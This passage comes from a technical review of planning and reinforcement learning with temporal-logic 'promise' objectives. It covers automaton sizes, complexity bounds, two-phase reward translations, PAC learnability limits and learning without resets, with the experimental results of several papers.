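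Hahn and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case, because the problem is EXPTIME-complete in the automaton and 2EXPTIME-complete in the formula. Their lower-bound proof uses an ODP in which only the first promise matters. In its initial state, the agent earns 1 if it promises a certain property and 0 if it doesn't, and it can never return to that state. If the agent can satisfy the property with probability 1, the optimal value is 1. Otherwise, no valid strategy includes the promise, and the value is 0.

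Any method that finds near-optimal strategies for ODPs can therefore decide whether an agent can satisfy a property with probability 1. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis showed in 1995 that deciding this takes doubly exponential time for LTL formulas. One of the two exponentials comes from translating the formula into an automaton, so the problem still takes exponential time when the designer supplies the automaton directly.

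### How large the automata get

Hahn and colleagues tested the complementation step on 10,000 random LTL formulas with four propositions each, because worst-case results are weak evidence about typical cases. They translated each formula into a Büchi automaton, complemented it with a time limit of 600 seconds, and then reduced the result in ways that keep it good for MDPs. The program finished in 99.47% of cases.

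| Stage | Mean number of states | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Original automaton | 4.09 | 34 |
| After complementation | 48,367 | 25,107,909 |
| After removing states that cannot lead to acceptance | 3,749 | 9,152,588 |
| After merging states that behave identically in the second phase | 23.80 | 9,958 |
| After merging second-phase states that accept the same sequences | 7.77 | 327 |
| After merging identically behaving states everywhere | 7.03 | 320 |

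The mean after complementation is so high because of a few extreme cases. The five largest automata together have about 101.5 million states, roughly a fifth of the total. The largest came from an original with 14 states and shrank to 60, which took about four and a half minutes, compared with 0.4 seconds for the average formula.

The authors conclude that the size of the automaton is "not a showstopper". The results support this for single formulas of this kind, although the averages presumably leave out the 53 formulas that ran out of time, which may have been the hardest. But as the paper describes it, the test did not involve collections of promises. Ten promises with four states each, none of them shared, would give a collection automaton with 41 states, more than the largest original automaton in the test. It is therefore still unclear how quickly the automata grow with the number of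 different promises.

### Recognising and shrinking these automata

A designer might be able to avoid the construction by using an ordinary Büchi automaton that happens to be good for MDPs. Hahn and colleagues tried this for 1,000 random formulas in their earlier paper. A standard tool produced a deterministic automaton for 315 of them. They showed that 115 of the other 685 automata were good for MDPs, but could not show this for the remaining 570, in 69 cases because time ran out.

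Their method was incomplete, so a failure did not prove that an automaton was unsuitable. Schewe and colleagues later found a procedure that always gives the right answer, in a paper last revised in December 2025. The procedure takes exponential time, and they show that deciding whether an automaton is suitable is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Finding the smallest equivalent good-for-MDPs automaton is also PSPACE-hard, even if the question is only whether two states are enough. They also describe Büchi automata with n + 2 states for which every equivalent good-for-MDPs automaton needs at least 2ⁿ states.

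Converting a deterministic Streett automaton into a Büchi automaton can make it exponentially larger. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022), by the same six authors as the ODP paper, avoids this growth by extending the good-for-MDPs property to alternating automata.

Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025), in *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning*, also shrink automata, but in polynomial time and without requiring the smallest possible result. They treat the agent's choices as part of the input, which makes the automaton deterministic, and apply a minimisation algorithm developed for two-player games. This can introduce new choices, which they resolve at random. For a formula requiring that messages be acknowledged within a bounded number of steps, the method reduced an automaton from 261 states to 21. It can be slow, however, and in one case took 128 seconds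 to reduce 129 states to 66.

For some promises, it is better to build a small automaton from the start. Weinhuber and colleagues construct one directly for formulas that require a finite pattern to occur infinitely often, such as "a, and then b exactly ten steps later". The agent follows one attempt at the pattern at a time and may abandon it at any step to start again. Since it gets infinitely many chances, it does not matter how often it starts at the wrong moment. For this example the automaton has 11 states, while the smaller of the two automata from general methods still had 514 states after reduction.

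*Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) instead starts from formulas about finite sequences. If these require that something bad never happens, or that something good eventually happens, the resulting automata are simple enough for a standard algorithm to minimise. The promise to stay out of the clean lab until decontamination is of the first type, and the promise to repay a loan eventually is of the second.

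An automaton with fewer states is not always easier to learn with. In one experiment in the earlier paper by Hahn and colleagues, an agent learned the optimal strategy with a 275-state automaton that never offered more than two choices at a time. With the same learning settings, it failed with a seven-state automaton that offered more choices at a time.

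## Planning, learning and the experiments

Once the promises are part of a Büchi automaton, the problem becomes a finite MDP with a lexicographic objective, in which keeping the promises takes priority over maximising discounted reward. The six authors solved this problem in 2023 for their reward machines, and they reuse that solution for ODPs.

### Planning with known probabilities

The 2023 procedure of Hahn and colleagues first finds the states from which the agent can succeed with probability 1. To do this, the planner removes every state that cannot reach an accepting transition. Then it removes every action that might lead to a removed state, and every state with no actions left. These removals may leave other states unable to reach an accepting transition, so the planner repeats both steps until nothing changes. For the removed states, it computes the best probability of success with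 a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints.

The planner then deletes every action that lowers the probability of success, and a second linear program finds the highest discounted reward that the remaining actions allow.

An ODP doesn't need the first linear program, because a strategy that succeeds with probability below 1 is invalid. In the laboratory, a robot disabled by the zapper can never reach an accepting transition, so the planner removes that state. It then removes the action of trying the south door, however small the risk of being disabled.

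The strategy with the highest reward may still break the promises. In the a/b example, the planner removes no actions, and the solution to the second linear program is to play a forever. Hahn and colleagues therefore let the agent follow this strategy for a long time and then switch to one that fulfils the promises. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.99, switching after step 688 lowers the total discounted reward by less than 0.1. The agent can still fulfil the promises after switching because the planner has already deleted the dangerous actions. It can also switch with a small probability at each step, so that it doesn't have to count them.

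### Turning accepting transitions into rewards

An agent that doesn't know the probabilities has to learn from rewards. In their 2019 paper on omega-regular objectives, Hahn and colleagues explain why the obvious scheme, a reward of 1 for every accepting transition, can favor the wrong strategy. Suppose one strategy always takes an accepting transition every ten steps. Another has a 0.5 probability of taking one at every step and a 0.5 probability of never taking any. The first strategy is better because it always meets the objective, but it earns an average of 0.1 per step, while the second earns 0.5.

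In their solution, each accepting transition leads to a new final state, the sink, with probability 1 − ζ, and otherwise continues as usual. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the sink and no other reward. A run with k accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζᵏ, and a run with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1, however rare they are. A failing run with ten accepting transitions therefore earns about 0.096 on average if ζ = 0.99, but only about 0.01 if ζ = 0.999. If ζ is close enough to 1, any strategy that maximises the chance of reaching the sink also maximises the chance of meeting the objective.

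How close ζ must be to 1 depends on the gap between the best strategies and the next best, and on how many accepting transitions the agent may take before it settles into its long-run behaviour. Both are usually unknown. In theory, any ζ between 0 and 1 is enough if some strategy succeeds with probability 1, as every valid strategy for an ODP does.

Q-learning can fail to find the better strategy when ζ is small. Hahn and colleagues tested a 41-state process in which the agent chooses between two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions along the way but none at its end, while the second has them only at its end, where they recur forever. After 20,000 episodes with ζ near 0, the agent's value estimates for the two chains were about equal, so it chose at random and succeeded with probability 0.5. With ζ close to 1, it chose the second chain and succeeded with probability 1. The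 second chain is better for every ζ, but when ζ is small, the difference is too slight to show in the learned estimates.

### Adding the discounted reward

The 2023 paper extends this method to two phases. In the reward phase, the agent collects its ordinary rewards. After each step it stays in this phase with probability λ and moves to the promise phase with probability 1 − λ. In the promise phase it earns nothing until an accepting transition takes it to the sink, which pays a bonus f. (The formal definition in the preprint swaps λ and 1 − λ, but the caption of its figure has them the right way round.)

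The random switch replaces discounting. The agent is still in the reward phase at step i with probability λⁱ⁻¹, the same weight that discounting gives to the reward at that step. Because the agent can't control when the phase ends, it must always be able to keep its promises. For suitable values of f and ζ, the best total is close to the optimal discounted reward plus f times the best probability of success.

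In the a/b example, the agent plays a in the reward phase and b in the promise phase. With λ = 0.9 this earns 10 + f, the highest possible total, so the translated problem has an optimal strategy although the original has none. When the agent returns to the original process, it has to choose a time to switch, as in planning, so it can again only approximate this total.

The bonus must be large enough that no amount of ordinary reward can justify a lower probability of success. Hahn and colleagues prove that it is enough to choose

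f ≥ d / (λ(p − p′)) + 1,

where d is the largest possible difference in discounted reward between two strategies, p is the best probability of success, and p′ is the highest probability below p that a simple strategy can have. (Their proof writes γ for the discount factor.) With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.99, d can be as high as 100. If the best strategy always succeeds and a risky one succeeds with probability 0.8, like the robot that tries to fix the wire, the bound is 100 / (0.99 × 0.2) + 1 ≈ 506.

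A smaller risk of failure requires a larger bonus. In the earlier laboratory calculation, trying the south door was worth 118.8 and failed with probability 0.01, while the safe route was worth 100. The robot will choose the safe route only if 0.01 × f exceeds 18.8, so the bonus f must be more than 1,880. It may have to be larger still, because the reward phase can end before the robot reaches the door, which reduces the chance that the risky plan loses the bonus.

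Promises are meant to spare the designer from calculating a penalty for failure. They do so in planning, but learning still requires a penalty, f, and its size again depends on probabilities that are unknown at the start. Choosing a huge value would avoid the calculation, but small errors in the estimated probability of success would then probably outweigh differences in ordinary reward, so learning would take longer.

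### The tests

Hahn and colleagues tested the two-phase method on nine problems in 2023, using Q-learning with a table that has one entry for each state and action. The combined processes had between 6 and 1,254 states, and learning took between 0.30 and 165 seconds. These are five of the nine:

| Task | States | f | Episodes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheapest path, not the shortest | 6 | 10 | 3,000 | 0.56 |
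| Receive advances in return for promises | 16 | 10 | 3,000 | 0.71 |
| Patrol the office with the dangling wire | 876 | 10 | 350,000 | 165.05 |
| Office task with preferences | 1,248 | 100 | 200,000 | 77.27 |
| Office task with preferences and the wire | 1,254 | 100 | 250,000 | 111.01 |

In all nine cases, the learned strategy's value matched the one from the linear programs. This is a strong check, and it shows that f can be much smaller than the worst-case bound. But the check requires the true probabilities, so a designer facing an unknown environment couldn't use it to find out whether f was large enough. The office tasks also needed help with exploration, so Hahn and colleagues started the table with high values, which encourages the agent to try actions it knows little about.

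The laboratory example is the only learning experiment with an ODP in the 2024 paper. Hahn and colleagues combined the promise automaton with the two-phase method and computed the robot's strategy in 20 minutes on an Intel i7-8750H, a laptop processor. They argue that once the automaton exists, the method scales about as well as earlier lexicographic algorithms. Their other experiments focus on the size of the automata.

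The laboratory run shows that the parts work together, but not how well the method performs in general. Hahn and colleagues did not compare it with other methods or try it on large or continuous environments. They also did not use neural networks, which most modern reinforcement learning relies on when a table would be too big. The robot has no choice of promises, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent can learn which ones are worth making. The 16-state problem with advances comes closest to testing this.

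### What the agent has to know in advance

The learning agent needs the automata for the guards and promises because it has to update their states after every step, but it doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or the rewards.

Research on RDPs has tried to remove this requirement for dependence on the past. Murjani and Patel credit Abadi and Brafman with the first method for learning and solving an unknown RDP, and Cipollone and colleagues (2023) with the first provably efficient method for recorded data. The later method's guarantee holds only if the data are sufficient to distinguish the true model from the other candidates.

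Murjani and Patel's algorithm checks this for two given candidates. It runs both automata side by side and searches for a situation, reachable under the recorded policy, in which the models predict different observations. Its results matched a brute-force comparison on all 3,700 pairs of models tested. If the data can't distinguish the models, a further search can identify an experiment that would. In one of their examples, a freight planner avoids a route for one period after every late delivery, so the records never show whether the delays would have continued. A single shipment during that period would show this.

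Another approach does not use an explicit automaton for the environment. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) give the agent a limited set of memory states. Their algorithm gradually adjusts both how the memory changes and how the agent acts to increase the reward. On five tasks, it did better than methods that train the memory to predict future observations. They also prove that the algorithm approaches a point where small adjustments no longer help, though a better strategy may exist.

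Extending this work to promises would be harder. A guard affects transitions and rewards that the agent can observe, so the agent can learn from data what the guard means. But no finite record can show whether the agent has kept a promise to visit the clean lab infinitely often, and the agent never receives the payoff ⊥ at any particular step. It therefore couldn't learn from experience what it had promised, so the designer has to supply the automaton for promises like this one.

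### Limits on guarantees

Q-learning converges to the right values in the long run, but a designer also wants to know how much experience is enough. The usual standard is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The designer chooses two small numbers, ε and δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm must return a strategy whose value is within ε of the best. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with the number of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ.

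In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that a learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy for an LTL objective, with high probability and from a number of samples bounded in advance, only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the agent has met the objective. "Repay within five steps" meets this condition, but "repay eventually" and "visit the lab infinitely often" do not.

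A two-state example shows why the number of tries an agent needs to learn can't be bounded using only the number of states and actions. The agent has to stay in its initial state forever. Action a always keeps it there, while action b makes it leave with probability p at each step. An agent that always plays b will eventually leave and fail. But if p is one in a million, the agent needs about three million tries to have a 95% chance of seeing b make it leave, and p can be arbitrarily small. Discounted reward doesn't have this problem, because a tiny change in the probabilities changes it only slightly.

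In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) obtain a guarantee by adding a parameter, the ε-recurrence time T. Under any fixed strategy, a finite process ends up in a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. T is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the process has visited every state in such a set twice. For an MDP, T is the largest such value over all strategies that always choose the same action in the same state. In the two-state example, T grows as p shrinks, so the number of samples can grow too.

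Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities by counting. Until it has tried an action often enough in a given state, it assumes the action guarantees success, which encourages exploration. It repeatedly computes the best strategy under these assumptions, follows it for T steps and updates the counts. It stops when the current strategy no longer reaches, within T steps, actions that it hasn't tried often enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is within 6ε of the best probability of success, and the number of samples is polynomial if T is counted as one of the parameters.

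The guarantee requires a lot of time and data. In a test with 12 states, four actions, ε = 1/20, δ = 1/10 and T = 19, the algorithm took about 40 minutes. By the paper's formula, it needs about 71 million samples of an action in a state before it can rely on the estimate, and even then the result is only guaranteed to be within 0.3 of the best probability. In practice, Perez and colleagues only saw it return optimal strategies, and they suggest that far fewer samples may be enough.

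The result doesn't apply directly to ODPs. A strategy that keeps its promises with probability 0.999 is nearly optimal by this standard, but in an ODP it is invalid and has value ⊥. The algorithm also maximises only the probability of success, with no second objective for reward. The designer must know T or a bound on it, which requires some knowledge of the environment, such as its smallest transition probability.

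### Learning without resets

The experiments with the 2019 and 2023 methods divide learning into episodes, and the agent returns to the start after each one. A robot in a real building may not have such a reset. Kazemi and colleagues address this case in their 2026 paper on average rewards.

Their main method requires a communicating environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The objective must also be an absolute liveness property, which means that adding any finite prefix to a successful run leaves it successful. GF a and FG a qualify, but "never enter the clean lab before decontamination" does not, because a single early mistake violates it permanently. Under these conditions, the best probability of success is always 0 or 1.

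The laboratory meets neither condition, because a disabled robot can't recover and one of the promises is of the excluded kind. The method suits tasks in which the agent can always make up for its mistakes.

Even then, the automaton can get stuck. For the objective "eventually always a, or eventually always not a", it has to commit to one of the two, and if it commits early, it may choose the wrong one. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that returns the automaton, but not the environment, to its initial state and gives the agent a penalty. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition. This simple reward failed in 2019, but it works here because no mistake is permanent, so the agent can't gain by accepting a risk of failure. The penalty must be large enough to stop the agent from resetting forever.

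Kazemi and colleagues compared this method with the 2019 method and another translation from 2020, without resetting the environment. They trained each method on each example with 200 random combinations of settings, for 10 million steps per combination. On many examples, no combination worked for the older methods, while the new method had some that worked on every example. The older methods were not designed to learn without resets, so the test mostly confirms a known weakness and is less useful for ranking the methods. When they tuned all three by hand and let the older two use resets, the new method was the fastest in only three of ten cases. On the two largest, it took roughly 2.6 and 5 times as long as the faster older method.

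*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* covers all omega-regular objectives, but its learning method solves a series of discounted problems and, as Kazemi and colleagues point out, relies on episodes.

Kazemi and colleagues also combine the objective with an ordinary reward, in a way that resembles the two phases in the 2023 work. At each step, with a small probability β, the agent enters a second phase in which it is penalized until it takes an accepting transition. It then returns to collecting rewards, so it must repeatedly show that it can meet the objective. A small enough fixed β, with suitable penalties, yields the near-optimal finite-memory strategies described earlier. If β instead shrinks towards 0 over time, the agent enters the second phase less and less often, and its long-run average reward reaches the optimum exactly. This requires unlimited memory, because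 the agent has to keep track of an ever smaller β.

In seven tests with at most 28 environment states, the learned strategies met the omega-regular objective with probability 1. Their average rewards were within 0.004 of the optimum in six tests and 0.1 below it in the seventh. Kazemi and colleagues describe their paper as the first to combine omega-regular and average-reward objectives in strict order of priority, although *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (2018) had already maximized average reward subject to an omega-regular constraint.
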